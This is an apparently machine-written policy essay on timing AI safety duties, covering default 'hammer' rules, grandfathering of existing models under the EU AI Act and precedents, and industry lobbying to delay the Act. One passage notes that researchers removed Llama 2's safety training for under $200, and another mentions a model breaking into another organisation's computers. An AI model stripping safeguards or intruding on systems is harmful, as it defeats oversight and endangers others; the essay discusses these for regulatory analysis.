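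A duty should not end by default when a month without protection would do more harm than a month of unnecessary compliance. Sunset clauses are better suited to exceptions and emergency measures. A grace period, an exemption for small developers or an order that halts one model can expire unless officials justify continuing it. Under the AI Act, the Commission's delegated powers, including the power to change the compute threshold, also continue by default. They last five years, then continue for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first five years end.

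### Default rules

The strongest way to deal with a missed deadline is a *default rule*, a legal consequence that follows automatically. The best-known example is in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments, which the US Congress passed in November 1984. Congress distrusted EPA by then. A 1976 law had given EPA 18 months to write the basic rules on hazardous waste, and the agency finished about two years late.

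The amendments phased in a ban on putting untreated hazardous waste in or on the land, with the last stage in May 1990. EPA could prevent a complete ban on a type of waste by specifying how companies had to treat it first. If EPA missed its deadline, the law's own restriction took effect, a provision lawyers call a "hammer".

| Waste | EPA's deadline | If EPA had no standard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
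| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban | EPA issued the rule on time |
| Wastes already restricted in California | 8 July 1987 | Ban above limits set in the law | EPA issued the rule on time, leaving some of the law's own limits in place |
| First third of the remaining listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Landfill only under extra conditions | EPA issued the rule on time but left out some wastes |
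| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Landfill only under extra conditions | EPA issued the rule on time but left out some wastes |
| Final third, plus anything left over | 8 May 1990 | Ban | EPA issued the rule on time |

By contrast, a 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that EPA had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set in environmental laws. The 1984 amendments also required rules on leaking underground petrol tanks to take effect by May 1987, but the only fallback was a basic interim rule for newly installed tanks. The required rules took effect in December 1988, 19 months late.

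Financial regulators did only slightly better than EPA usually does. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required several agencies to write hundreds of rules, mostly with no automatic consequences for lateness. By July 2012, according to the law firm Davis Polk, 221 of the deadlines had passed. The agencies had finished 81 of those rules, or 37%, and missed the deadlines for the other 140.

These comparisons can't isolate the hammer's effect, because EPA had only five big land-disposal dates to meet and could move staff to them from other work, while the Dodd-Frank agencies faced hundreds of deadlines at once. But the pattern within the hazardous waste law also suggests that the hammer helped. EPA finished the rules backed by a complete ban but postponed more of the work due in 1988 and 1989, when the consequence of missing a deadline was milder.

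The hammer worked because it gave industry a reason to help EPA finish the rules. Under an ordinary deadline, a company that produces waste gains from every month of delay, but under the amendments, delay could leave it with nowhere to send its waste. The ban was also clear enough to enforce without further work by EPA. And Congress let EPA postpone a restriction for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a particular waste.

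### When a default rule backfires

Rushing to meet a deadline can produce a weak rule. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out important parts of the rule EPA had finished in May 1990, because they let companies dilute some wastes without properly treating the toxic chemicals in them. An AI regulator facing a hammer provision, which imposes a default rule if the regulator misses its deadline, could similarly publish a weak test the day before. The law can reduce this risk by stating what the test must detect and by requiring a public draft several months earlier, so that outsiders can try the test.

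A very harsh default may also fail to push decision-makers to act. In 2011 Congress gave a joint committee a few months to agree on reducing the federal deficit by at least $1.2 trillion over ten years. If it failed, automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked would follow. The committee failed anyway because each side preferred the cuts to the other side's terms, and the cuts began in March 2013.

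Agencies can also soften a default that takes effect when they miss a deadline. Under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, if EPA was 18 months late in setting a limit on toxic emissions from an industry, each plant in that industry had to apply for its own limit. When many of these dates arrived together in 2002, EPA gave plants two more years to complete their applications. It agreed to a faster schedule only after the Sierra Club sued. A default therefore has to be one that the regulator and firms can carry out at short notice, or they will try to avoid it.

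For AI, the drafter has a choice of defaults if a test is not ready on time.

| Default | Who then wants the test finished | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The duty waits | Few people with influence | A long uncovered period |
| The regulator's published draft becomes binding | Developers who dislike the draft | A poor test stays in use |
| Outside evaluators must examine each model before release | Developers who want a predictable test | Too few evaluators |
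| No new frontier model may be released | Every developer with a model nearly ready | Legislators cancel the default |

Congress used the second option in its 1990 food labelling law. If the Food and Drug Administration had no final rules by November 1992, its proposed rules would count as final. The law required the proposals a year before the final rules, so the fallback already existed when the agency missed the deadline. The agency completed its final rules within two months.

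Stopping all releases would put the most pressure on developers to help finish the test, but it is the default most likely to backfire. A developer with a strong model ready to sell would lobby for repeal instead of for a better test, and a rival that was behind would gain from the delay. Stopping releases would also not cover models that companies use only internally. Making the draft test binding or requiring an outside examination is easier to defend because developers can comply with either. Ideally, if the final test is late, the law would make the draft binding and have an outside evaluator check for the dangers it does not cover.

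The regulator still needs a way to extend the deadline, because there may be too few evaluators. EPA's two-year extension would be far too long for AI. A regulator could instead have a single three-month extension, available only after it publishes evidence that no qualified evaluator is free. Developers would have to report monthly on their internal use of the model until the examination takes place.

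## Treatment of models already on the market

A safety duty can take effect on time and still exempt most of the models in use, because many laws apply new requirements only to products that reach the market afterwards. Lawyers call this exemption *grandfathering*, whether it is temporary or permanent.

Legislators often exempt existing products out of fairness, since a firm that followed the rules when it built something did nothing wrong. Adding a safeguard later is also usually more expensive than building it in. Exemptions win political support too, because owners of existing plants know what a new rule would cost them and lobby against it, while some of the firms that will build the next generation don't exist yet. Existing firms may even welcome a strict rule that binds only newcomers.

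The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the main argument against such relief in 1986. Firms that expect an exemption have less reason to prepare for rules they can see coming. An AI developer that expects its current models to be exempt, for example, has little reason to keep the records a future law will require.

An exemption also makes the old product more valuable compared with its replacement, so a strict rule for new plants can increase total pollution for decades. As an invented example, suppose an old boiler costs $40 per unit of electricity this year and $1 more each year, while a new one costs $45. The owner replaces the old boiler in year 5. If a law requires only new boilers to carry equipment that adds $15, the owner waits until year 20. The old boiler emits 10 tons a year, a new one without the equipment 5, and a new one with it 1. Emissions over the first 20 years are 200 tons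 with the law and 125 without it, and total emissions remain higher with the law until year 39.

The harm an exemption does depends on whether and how it ends. It can be open-ended, last until the owner makes a substantial change to the model, or shrink on a timetable.

### Old American power plants

New Source Review, a permit programme that Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977, exempted existing coal boilers until their owners substantially modified them. Large new boilers had to cut sulphur dioxide by up to 90%, which in practice meant installing a scrubber to clean the exhaust. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million.

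Congress expected the exemption to fade away because lawmakers thought boilers lasted about 30 years. But *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. The economist Robert Stavins and the legal scholars Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz had long argued that such exemptions keep old plants running.

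Old boilers might have survived for other reasons, such as cheap coal nearby, so the team compared exempt boilers with boilers subject to the programme, controlling for their characteristics, their location and the other sulphur rules they faced. The programme treated boilers differently depending on their size and use, which helped with the comparison. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a yearly chance of 1.6% instead of 4%. If those rates held for 20 years, 72% of exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 44% without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year.

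The effect on emissions is less certain. The 2022 version estimated that without the exemption, the boilers studied would have emitted 3.6 million short tons of sulphur dioxide in 1998 instead of 5.2 million. It put the damage that year at up to $65 billion, while the published version gives a conservative estimate of up to $2.5 billion a year. A schedule-writer should rely on the findings about retirement and running hours, which have the same direction in both versions, and treat the dollar figures with caution.

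The 2022 version also found a smaller effect where states had strict sulphur rules of their own. A second rule that covers old plants removes much of the advantage of being old. The Acid Rain Program applied such a rule nationally from 1995.

In an essay for The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016), Revesz, who co-wrote the boiler study, and Jack Lienke call the exemption a "tragic flaw." Other environmental lawyers doubt that the government could have made strict limits on old plants work in the 1970s. If they are right, that would justify a temporary exemption, but Congress set no end date.

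Because owners lost the exemption only if they modified a plant, they had a strong incentive to describe rebuilding as maintenance. In 1999 the US government sued seven electricity companies for doing this. In 2003 the EPA tried to settle the matter by letting owners replace equipment worth up to 20% of a unit's value without losing the exemption. A federal appeals court struck down that rule in 2006, 29 years after Congress created the programme.

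### Trucks bought ahead of a deadline

An exemption for existing products also gives buyers a reason to buy before new rules take effect. In January 2001, EPA set new limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from diesel trucks, starting with model year 2007 engines. Trucks with older engines remained legal, while the cleaner engines added several thousand dollars to a truck's price and hauliers worried about their reliability.

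American firms bought about 284,000 of the heaviest class of truck in 2006 and about 151,000 in 2007. A weaker freight market explains part of the fall, but the economists Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins found that sales spiked just before the emissions standards took effect and slumped by a similar amount afterwards. Buyers had mostly bought a few months early, but their trucks could run for well over a decade with dirtier engines.

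An AI developer could similarly release a model early, perhaps with less testing, to beat a cut-off. There is little sign that this happened in Europe. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's cut-off for general-purpose models, although releasing it a week earlier would have postponed the company's duties for that model by two years. The exemption probably made little difference, because the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year. A developer would have a much stronger reason to hurry if the duty were a test that could block the release.

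### Bank capital that counted for less each year

The Basel Committee found a way to limit both problems when it tightened bank capital rules after the financial crisis. Banks had counted various hybrid securities, part debt and part equity, as capital that would absorb losses. Many of these securities absorbed little in the crisis, and the new rules, Basel III, no longer accepted them.

Banks could still count the old securities up to a cap, which started at 90% of the amount outstanding on 1 January 2013 and fell by ten percentage points every January until it reached zero in 2022. A bank that started with €10 billion of old securities could count at most €9 billion in 2013, €5 billion in 2017 and €1 billion in 2021. The cap applied to the total, so if the bank had bought back €3 billion, it could count the remaining €7 billion in full through 2015.

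The Committee also generally limited the transition to securities that banks had issued before 12 September 2010, the day it announced the plan. Banks therefore had little to gain from issuing more of them before 2013. EPA, by contrast, gave truck buyers almost six years' notice and exempted every truck they bought in the meantime.

In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress gave smaller American banks an open-ended exemption. Bank holding companies with less than $15 billion in assets could keep counting trust preferred securities, a common type of hybrid, as capital if they had issued them before 19 May 2010. This was a reasonable concession for small banks with few other ways to raise capital, and the early cut-off kept the exempt amount from growing.

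A safety test is hard to phase in this way, because a developer cannot meaningfully test 70% of a model. But a law could gradually restrict the use of an untested model, for example by capping the computing power a company may use to serve it and lowering the cap every month.

### Article 111 of the AI Act

The EU chose different exemptions for different kinds of AI. The table is based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's page *Article 111*, which shows the text before and after the Omnibus.

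| What is already on the market | When its exemption ends |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems released before their duties start | When their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video, released before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026, for machine-readable marking |
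| Banned practices | No exemption |

The marking exemption is the simplest. It lasted four months, two months less than the European Commission had proposed, and ended whether or not anyone had changed the system.

The exemption for high-risk systems is much broader. According to the Omnibus's preamble, it covers a whole "type and model", so a firm that has lawfully sold a single unit before the cut-off can keep selling identical units with no additional requirements or certification. A firm with a nearly finished hiring tool therefore has a reason to make one sale by 1 December 2027. The exemption has no end date, except for systems meant for public authorities.

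The Omnibus also made the exempt group larger. The 2024 text exempted high-risk systems released before 2 August 2026. The new text ties the cut-off to the date when the duties start, so postponing the duties also postponed the cut-off. For uses such as hiring, the cut-off moved by 16 months. For AI inside regulated products, the duties moved by 12 months, but the natural reading of the text moves the cut-off by 24 months, from August 2026 to August 2028. A product released in those two years would have had to comply from August 2027 under the old law and may never have to under the new one. The larger exemption has received far less attention than the postponement, though its effects could last longer.

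An exemption that ends when the design changes also discourages improvement. Suppose a vendor discovers that its exempt hiring tool is unfair to older applicants, and that the best repair requires a redesign. The redesign would make the tool subject to every high-risk duty, so the vendor has a reason to leave it as it is. The law should let a firm keep its exemption after a change that only reduces risk, provided the firm documents the change.

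### A model updated every month

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model on 1 July 2025, a month before the EU's duties begin, and updates it on the first of every month. The original training used 8 × 10^24 operations. Each update uses another 4 × 10^23, or 5% of the original amount. By August 2027 the company has made 25 updates, which together used more computing than the original training.

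The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all 25 versions as the same model. Under their interpretation, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes anything the provider later does to it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

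A firm other than the original provider becomes the provider of a modified model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission considers a change significant if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

| Who changes the model | When it counts as new | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
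| The original company, with monthly updates | Never | 2 August 2027 |
| The original company, with a new large pretraining run | On release of the resulting model | At once |
| An outside firm, with the same monthly updates | Seventh update, 1 February 2026, if the updates count together | At once, for the modification |

The guidelines do not say whether an outside firm's successive updates count together. If they count separately, the firm's model never becomes new either, because each update uses only 5%.

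Law firms read the exemption similarly. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* defends it as sensible because compliance takes time and effort. If both the original and the modified version came out before August 2025, both are exempt until August 2027. Clifford Chance (2025) conclude that an outside firm that significantly changes an exempt model after the cut-off must comply, but only for the modified version.

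After its sixth update, on 1 January 2026, the company's model also passes the Act's threshold for systemic risk, with total training compute of 1.04 × 10^25 operations. Under the guidelines, providers are supposed to track this total throughout a model's life, but the exemption for older models also applies throughout their lives. The heavier duties for such models would therefore apparently wait until August 2027 as well.

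The Commission had practical reasons for its broad definition. Providers produce many versions by compressing, merging and retraining models, and preparing full documentation for each would be burdensome. The definition also benefits the public when a model is already covered, because the provider must keep assessing the risks through every update. It is a problem only when combined with an exemption, because a model can then change greatly and still remain outside the law.

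The one-third test for outsiders is also weak because someone can undo a model's safety training for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet its test today and calls the test primarily forward-looking.

High-risk systems need case-by-case judgment. One example is a hiring tool that a vendor first sells on 1 November 2027 and updates every month. The Act's preamble equates a significant change in design with a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider had not planned for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the legal requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, works through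 such cases. If an employer starts using the tool to judge its own staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Retraining on the past year's applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist and replacing the underlying language model are harder to classify.

Schnurr adds that a provider can write a broad original assessment, so that more of its later changes count as planned. But an exempt tool may never have had a conformity assessment, and without one nobody can tell which later changes count as planned. In May 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidance on how modifications shift responsibility between firms, according to its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

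A system can become riskier even if nobody changes it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor's software scores patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's software uses the score to set alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its score under a plan it declared in advance. Neither system counts as substantially modified, but the alarms now rely on scores they were not designed for and may work less well.

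A better rule would use capability tests to compare each update with the version on sale at the cut-off. Suppose the law treats a model as new once its capability score has risen by 10%, and each monthly update raises the score by 3%. The model would never count as new if each update were compared only with the previous month's version, but it would count as new at the fourth update if compared with the version at the cut-off.

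### How far the power-plant comparison holds

Companies replace AI models within a year or two, whereas exempt boilers lasted for decades. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its paid service in October 2025, 16 months after release, and Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, after 22 months. Exempting existing AI models does less damage than exempting boilers did, because competition pushes companies to replace the models.

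But a short life also makes a distant end date nearly useless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before August 2025 and was gone long before August 2027, so it spent its whole commercial life outside the EU's duties. To see how much the end date matters, suppose that use of an exempt model halves every h months. If the exemption lasts E months, the total exempt use is

(h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−E/h)),

measured in months of use at the initial level.

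| Length of exemption | Use halves every 6 months | Use halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| 24 months | 8.1 | 13.0 |
| 6 months | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 2.8 |

If models are replaced quickly, ending the exemption after 24 months prevents only about 6% of the exempt use, while ending it after three months prevents about 70%. The right-hand column gives the results if models stay in use longer, perhaps because the exemption itself makes them cheaper to offer. Short exemptions hardly get worse in that case, so they also protect against misjudging how long models last.

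Three differences make AI harder to deal with than boilers. The first is that a company cannot recall published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own machine indefinitely. The Commission can recall a model from the market, which works for a model on the company's own servers but does not remove private copies.

An old model can also become more capable without retraining. In 2024 researchers at Princeton gave GPT-4 Turbo a better set of tools for reading and editing code, and its success rate on a collection of real software problems rose from 1.3% to 12.5%. A rule based on training compute would not have captured this gain. Schnurr's list of changes that can alter a system's risk includes new tools, revised instructions and software that lets a model plan and act on its own. A legal definition of "new" should cover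 these changes too.

Finally, developers can use an old model to help build its successors. If an exempt model spends an extra year improving other models, those improvements remain after the company retires it, whereas a boiler kept in service for an extra year adds only that year's pollution.

### Three ways to cover existing models

A drafter can limit the exemption by setting a fixed end date or by attaching the duty to continued service or to the company.

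| Design | Model on the company's servers | Published weights | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | Exempt until the date, then covered | The company must comply, but copies remain | A late date outlasts the model |
| Duty on continued service | Covered for as long as anyone offers or uses it | Covers businesses that host it, but hardly private users | Companies may withdraw models suddenly |
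| Duty on the company | Covered indirectly, from the first day | The company must report what it learns | Nobody has to test a particular model |

A fixed end date is the easiest rule to understand and enforce. It also gives providers time for work that is difficult to do retrospectively, such as reconstructing where the training data came from. Some of this work is impossible, so the EU's guidelines don't require providers of older models to retrain them or make them unlearn material where past actions can't be remedied that way, as long as the providers disclose and justify the gaps. That exemption makes a two-year wait harder to defend, since a company needs only a few weeks to disclose that records are missing.

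Under a duty on continued service, each month of offering or using a model counts as a new act that must meet current requirements. Nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes new, and releasing a model early doesn't exempt it from later requirements. A company can withdraw a model that cannot pass the required test, but this can hurt customers who have built products on it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company brought it back within days. A grace period of about three months would give most customers time to switch.

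Duties on the company need no exemption for old models. Whistleblower protection and incident reporting can apply from the first day to everything a developer runs, because neither requires changes to existing models. The regulator needs to know if a model breaks into another organisation's computers, even if that model is exempt from other duties.

These designs work best together. Reporting duties should apply to the company immediately. Testing duties should apply to every hosted or internally used model after about three months, starting with the most capable. If a longer exemption is politically necessary, it should protect only models released before the government published the bill, as Basel III did with old securities. The exemption should end for a model as soon as its tested capabilities rise by a set amount.

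Published weights need separate treatment because a law can achieve most of its effect only before release. For weights that are already public, a regulator can still require the original developer to test the model with current tools and warn of what it finds, and require large hosting services to apply safeguards. For weights that have yet to be published, the duty to test should start earlier than for hosted models and allow no exemption based on release date, because a developer that rushes out weights before the deadline cannot fix them or switch them off afterwards, as it could with a hosted model.

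## Industry pressure to delay

A company that cannot get an exemption for its existing models can ask legislators to postpone the duty for everyone. Some of these requests are reasonable, because firms can't follow a standard that nobody has written. In other cases, companies use a real gap in preparation to gain time or a second chance to weaken the law. The campaign to delay the EU's AI Act included both kinds of request.

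### The campaign over the AI Act's dates

Some governments wanted a pause before companies asked for one in their best-known letter. Poland, which then chaired the Council, raised the idea at a ministers' meeting on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. In April 2025 the EU had passed a "stop-the-clock" law that postponed some of its rules on companies' environmental and human-rights reporting, and a Polish paper suggested doing the same for AI, as the legal news service Out-Law reported. By December 2025, legislators had gone further on sustainability and agreed to release most of the covered companies from those duties altogether.

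On 3 July 2025, 46 executives urged the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) names executives from Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and the French AI developer Mistral among the main signatories. They wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models. The general-purpose duties were due to start 30 days after the request.

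The European Commission refused the next day, and Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) reported the refusal as final. The transcript of the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) is less definite. Spokesman Thomas Regnier said there was "no pause" because the deadlines were law. But he added that a simplification bill was coming later in the year, and that the Commission could discuss when signatories would start following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

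A reporter at the briefing asked about an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said that firms should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The reporter pointed out that nobody expected the standards before the summer of 2026. That would delay the high-risk duties until at least the summer of 2027, a year later than the law required. Regnier replied that the standards would be ready when they were ready.

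On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations also wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025). Into the autumn, the Commission maintained its position against a delay, but its wording increasingly left open the possibility of one.

- On 22 September an official told the European Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium" (Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025)). That did not exclude a partial one.
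- On 7 November Regnier said that a "reflection" was under way (Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025)).
- On 19 November the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. It presented the changes as minor, with little success, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement*.

In spring 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed on a deal that set the fixed dates described earlier and reversed some of what the Commission had offered companies. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026) reports that providers must still register a system in the EU database when they decide it is not high-risk, and that they may use sensitive personal data to correct bias only when strictly necessary. As well as postponing duties, the deal delayed some help for companies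 by giving national authorities until August 2027, a year longer than before, to set up supervised test environments.

### Capture or missing standards

Campaign groups read this history as capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with companies' lobbying papers and finds close matches. Meta had asked for a pause in the whole Act, and the trade associations CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope for at least 12 months between the standards and the duties. The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*.

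Those sums cover every EU law on digital matters, so they don't show how much was spent on delaying the AI Act. DigitalEurope (2026) also rejects the label "Big Tech". It says its 120 corporate members include makers of machinery, medical technology and energy systems, and that each member has one vote. It also says these industries have real difficulty with the Act. In its reply, DigitalEurope doesn't deny asking for the delay.

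Comparing requests with the final law is more informative than comparing them with the Commission's first draft.

| Request | Result in the final law |
|---|---|
| Two-year pause in the high-risk duties (46 executives) | 16 or 12 months |
| Two-year pause in the duties on general-purpose models (46 executives) | No pause |
| High-risk duties at least 12 months after the standards (DigitalEurope) | Fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready |
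| Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 (CCIA Europe) | Granted |
| No registration of systems that firms judge not to be high-risk (Dot Europe, a trade association) | Refused, though the Commission had proposed it |
| A year's grace for marking the output of existing systems (CCIA Europe) | Four months |

The industry got much of what it wanted on dates and far less on substance. The exact dates match those CCIA Europe sought, but this is little evidence of its influence, since the association had adopted the end dates in the Commission's proposal.

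The Commission may instead have been reacting to standards and national authorities that were late. It turned down the executives in July and proposed a delay only after the standards bodies had missed their second deadline, which fits this explanation. Support also went beyond large technology companies. The European Parliament's research service records that the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, backed tying the duties to the standards. Small firms wanted guidance and support tools more than changes to the law.

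The Commission had weak evidence for the length of the delay. It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did not count any harm to people assessed by unregulated systems in the meantime. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had rushed out three other sets of proposals that, like the proposal to delay, had no impact assessment.

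The missing standards justify a delay, but not one this broad. The European Union's amending regulation postponed three whole sections of the Act, including duties that need no technical standard. For example, the duty on employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them could have started in August 2026. Employers would have needed the Commission's late guidelines to classify borderline systems, but the Act's high-risk list already includes software that evaluates workers' performance. Lobbying is a more likely explanation for this duty's postponement than the missing standards, though hasty drafting would also explain it.

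In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) found that industry complained the EU's wider deregulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups complained it went too far.

### Why the frontier-model duties kept their dates

The amending regulation did not change the duties on general-purpose models, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns firms against treating it as a broad pause. The executives had asked for the same two-year delay for these duties, so lobbying alone cannot explain why the regulation delayed other duties but not these.

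A single EU office supervises the duties on general-purpose models, whereas the high-risk duties needed authorities in 27 countries. The code of practice for general-purpose models was ready before the duties began, and companies faced no fines in the first year, which gave them less reason to object. By the time the Commission proposed any postponement, the duties had applied for more than three months, so a pause would have meant suspending rules that developers were already following. Some lobbyists were still asking for a pause in March 2026.

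A company can ask for more time without needing it, as Mistral's behaviour shows. Its chief executive signed the letter asking for a pause, and about a week later the company said it would sign the code of practice.

### Colorado's two postponements

Colorado legislators postponed an AI law even though no standard was missing. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act in May 2024 but told legislators he had reservations and hoped they would improve it before it took effect in February 2026. A bill to amend it failed in May 2025. In August, Polis called a special session, mainly to deal with a budget gap, and legislators tried again to amend the law. Technology companies, the businesses that use their software and consumer advocates could not agree on who should be liable when an automated decision discriminated against someone. Legislators then changed only the start date, to 30 June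 2026.

In May 2026 legislators replaced the 2024 Act with a narrower one that focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results. The new Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, 11 months after the 2024 Act was originally due to start. Ordinary discrimination law gave people some protection throughout, but firms never had to carry out the risk assessments in the 2024 Act.

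If the talks in August 2025 had ended without a change to the original law, it would have taken effect in February 2026. That prospect did not push the law's opponents to compromise, because they correctly expected legislators to move the date. A start date puts pressure on the parties to compromise only if they believe it will hold.

### Lobbying over a federal law

In the United States, a federal statute can also delay duties by *preempting*, or overriding, state laws. If Congress bars state AI rules from the day a bill passes but starts the federal duties two years later, developers are bound by neither set of rules for two years, even if the federal duties are stricter than the state ones. Drafters can prevent this gap by keeping each state duty in force until a comparable federal duty applies.

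In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules over state ones. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Parekh also contrasts essays that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published on 30 November. Anthropic's Amodei wants Congress to make the rules binding. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brockman call for shared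 limits on capability, raised only as safeguards are shown to work, but they specify no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

A company that asks for regulation may be seeking an advantage. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, and a developer does gain when the law forces rivals to do what it already does. The request is more credible when the rule would also burden the company itself. A law requiring embedded evaluators would mostly burden Anthropic's rivals. But Amodei also proposes a longer wait than Anthropic has adopted before a new model helps build its successors, so that rule would constrain Anthropic too.

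### Cars that had to be 90% cleaner

The best-documented fight over when a demanding safety duty should take effect concerns American cars. In December 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) by 90% by model year 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by model year 1976. Nobody had yet shown how to do this in mass production, and Congress intended the deadline to force companies to work it out.

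The law allowed EPA to suspend the standards for one year if a carmaker showed that it had tried in good faith, that the technology was not available and that a delay was in the public interest. EPA also had to consult a study by the National Academy of Sciences and set interim standards at the strictest level that available technology could reach.

Carmakers applied for a one-year delay in early 1972, and EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused in May. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in February 1973, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*. The judges agreed that companies had to prove the technology was unavailable. But once companies had produced evidence, EPA had to show that its own prediction of success was reliable, and the court thought it had not. The judges also considered that wrongly refusing a delay could stop a major carmaker from selling cars, with severe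 effects on jobs, while wrongly granting one meant a year of somewhat dirtier new cars. The cost rule for start dates uses the same comparison, and in this case the court saw acting too early as the worse mistake.

Ruckelshaus granted the year in April 1973, and more delays followed.

| Decision | New model year for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | New model year for nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
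| EPA, April and July 1973 | 1976 | 1977 |
| Congress, June 1974, during the oil crisis | 1977 | 1978 |
| EPA, March 1975, over fears that catalysts emitted sulphuric acid | 1978 | No change |
| Congress, August 1977 | 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide | 1981, at a weaker limit |

The original hydrocarbon limit therefore took effect for new cars five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late, with temporary waivers for some engines. The original nitrogen oxides limit, 0.4 grams a mile, began to apply only in model year 1994, 18 years late.

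It is hard to say how much of the delay was the companies' fault. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. By early 1973 Honda had shown a small car engine that could meet the 1975 limits. American companies replied, fairly at the time, that the same approach might not work in a large sedan.

The severe penalty for missing the car emissions deadline made the deadline less believable. A carmaker that missed the standard could not legally sell its cars, and no government was likely to shut down General Motors. In 1977 carmakers prepared to build 1978 models that would break the law, and Congress changed the law. A ban on releasing frontier AI models could face the same problem if a large part of the economy came to depend on the companies subject to it.

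The interim standards for 1975 still allowed only about half as much hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide as the previous year's rules, with tighter limits in California. Carmakers met the standards by fitting catalytic converters to most new cars. So the country got much of the improvement on the original date, and companies gained experience with the device they later used to meet the full standard.

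### Banks that were late and banks that were early

The banking industry responded very differently to two packages of rules set by the same international body. Under Basel III, agreed in 2010, large banks had until January 2019 to hold high-quality capital, mainly shareholders' equity, worth 7% of their risk-weighted assets (a 4.5% minimum plus a 2.5% buffer). The largest banks had to hold more.

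In mid-2011 the large banks in the Basel Committee's survey had an average capital ratio of 7.1% under the new definitions, but many were below the target, with a combined shortfall of €486 billion. By mid-2015 the average was about 11.5%, and every large bank in the survey met the full requirement, three and a half years before the deadline.

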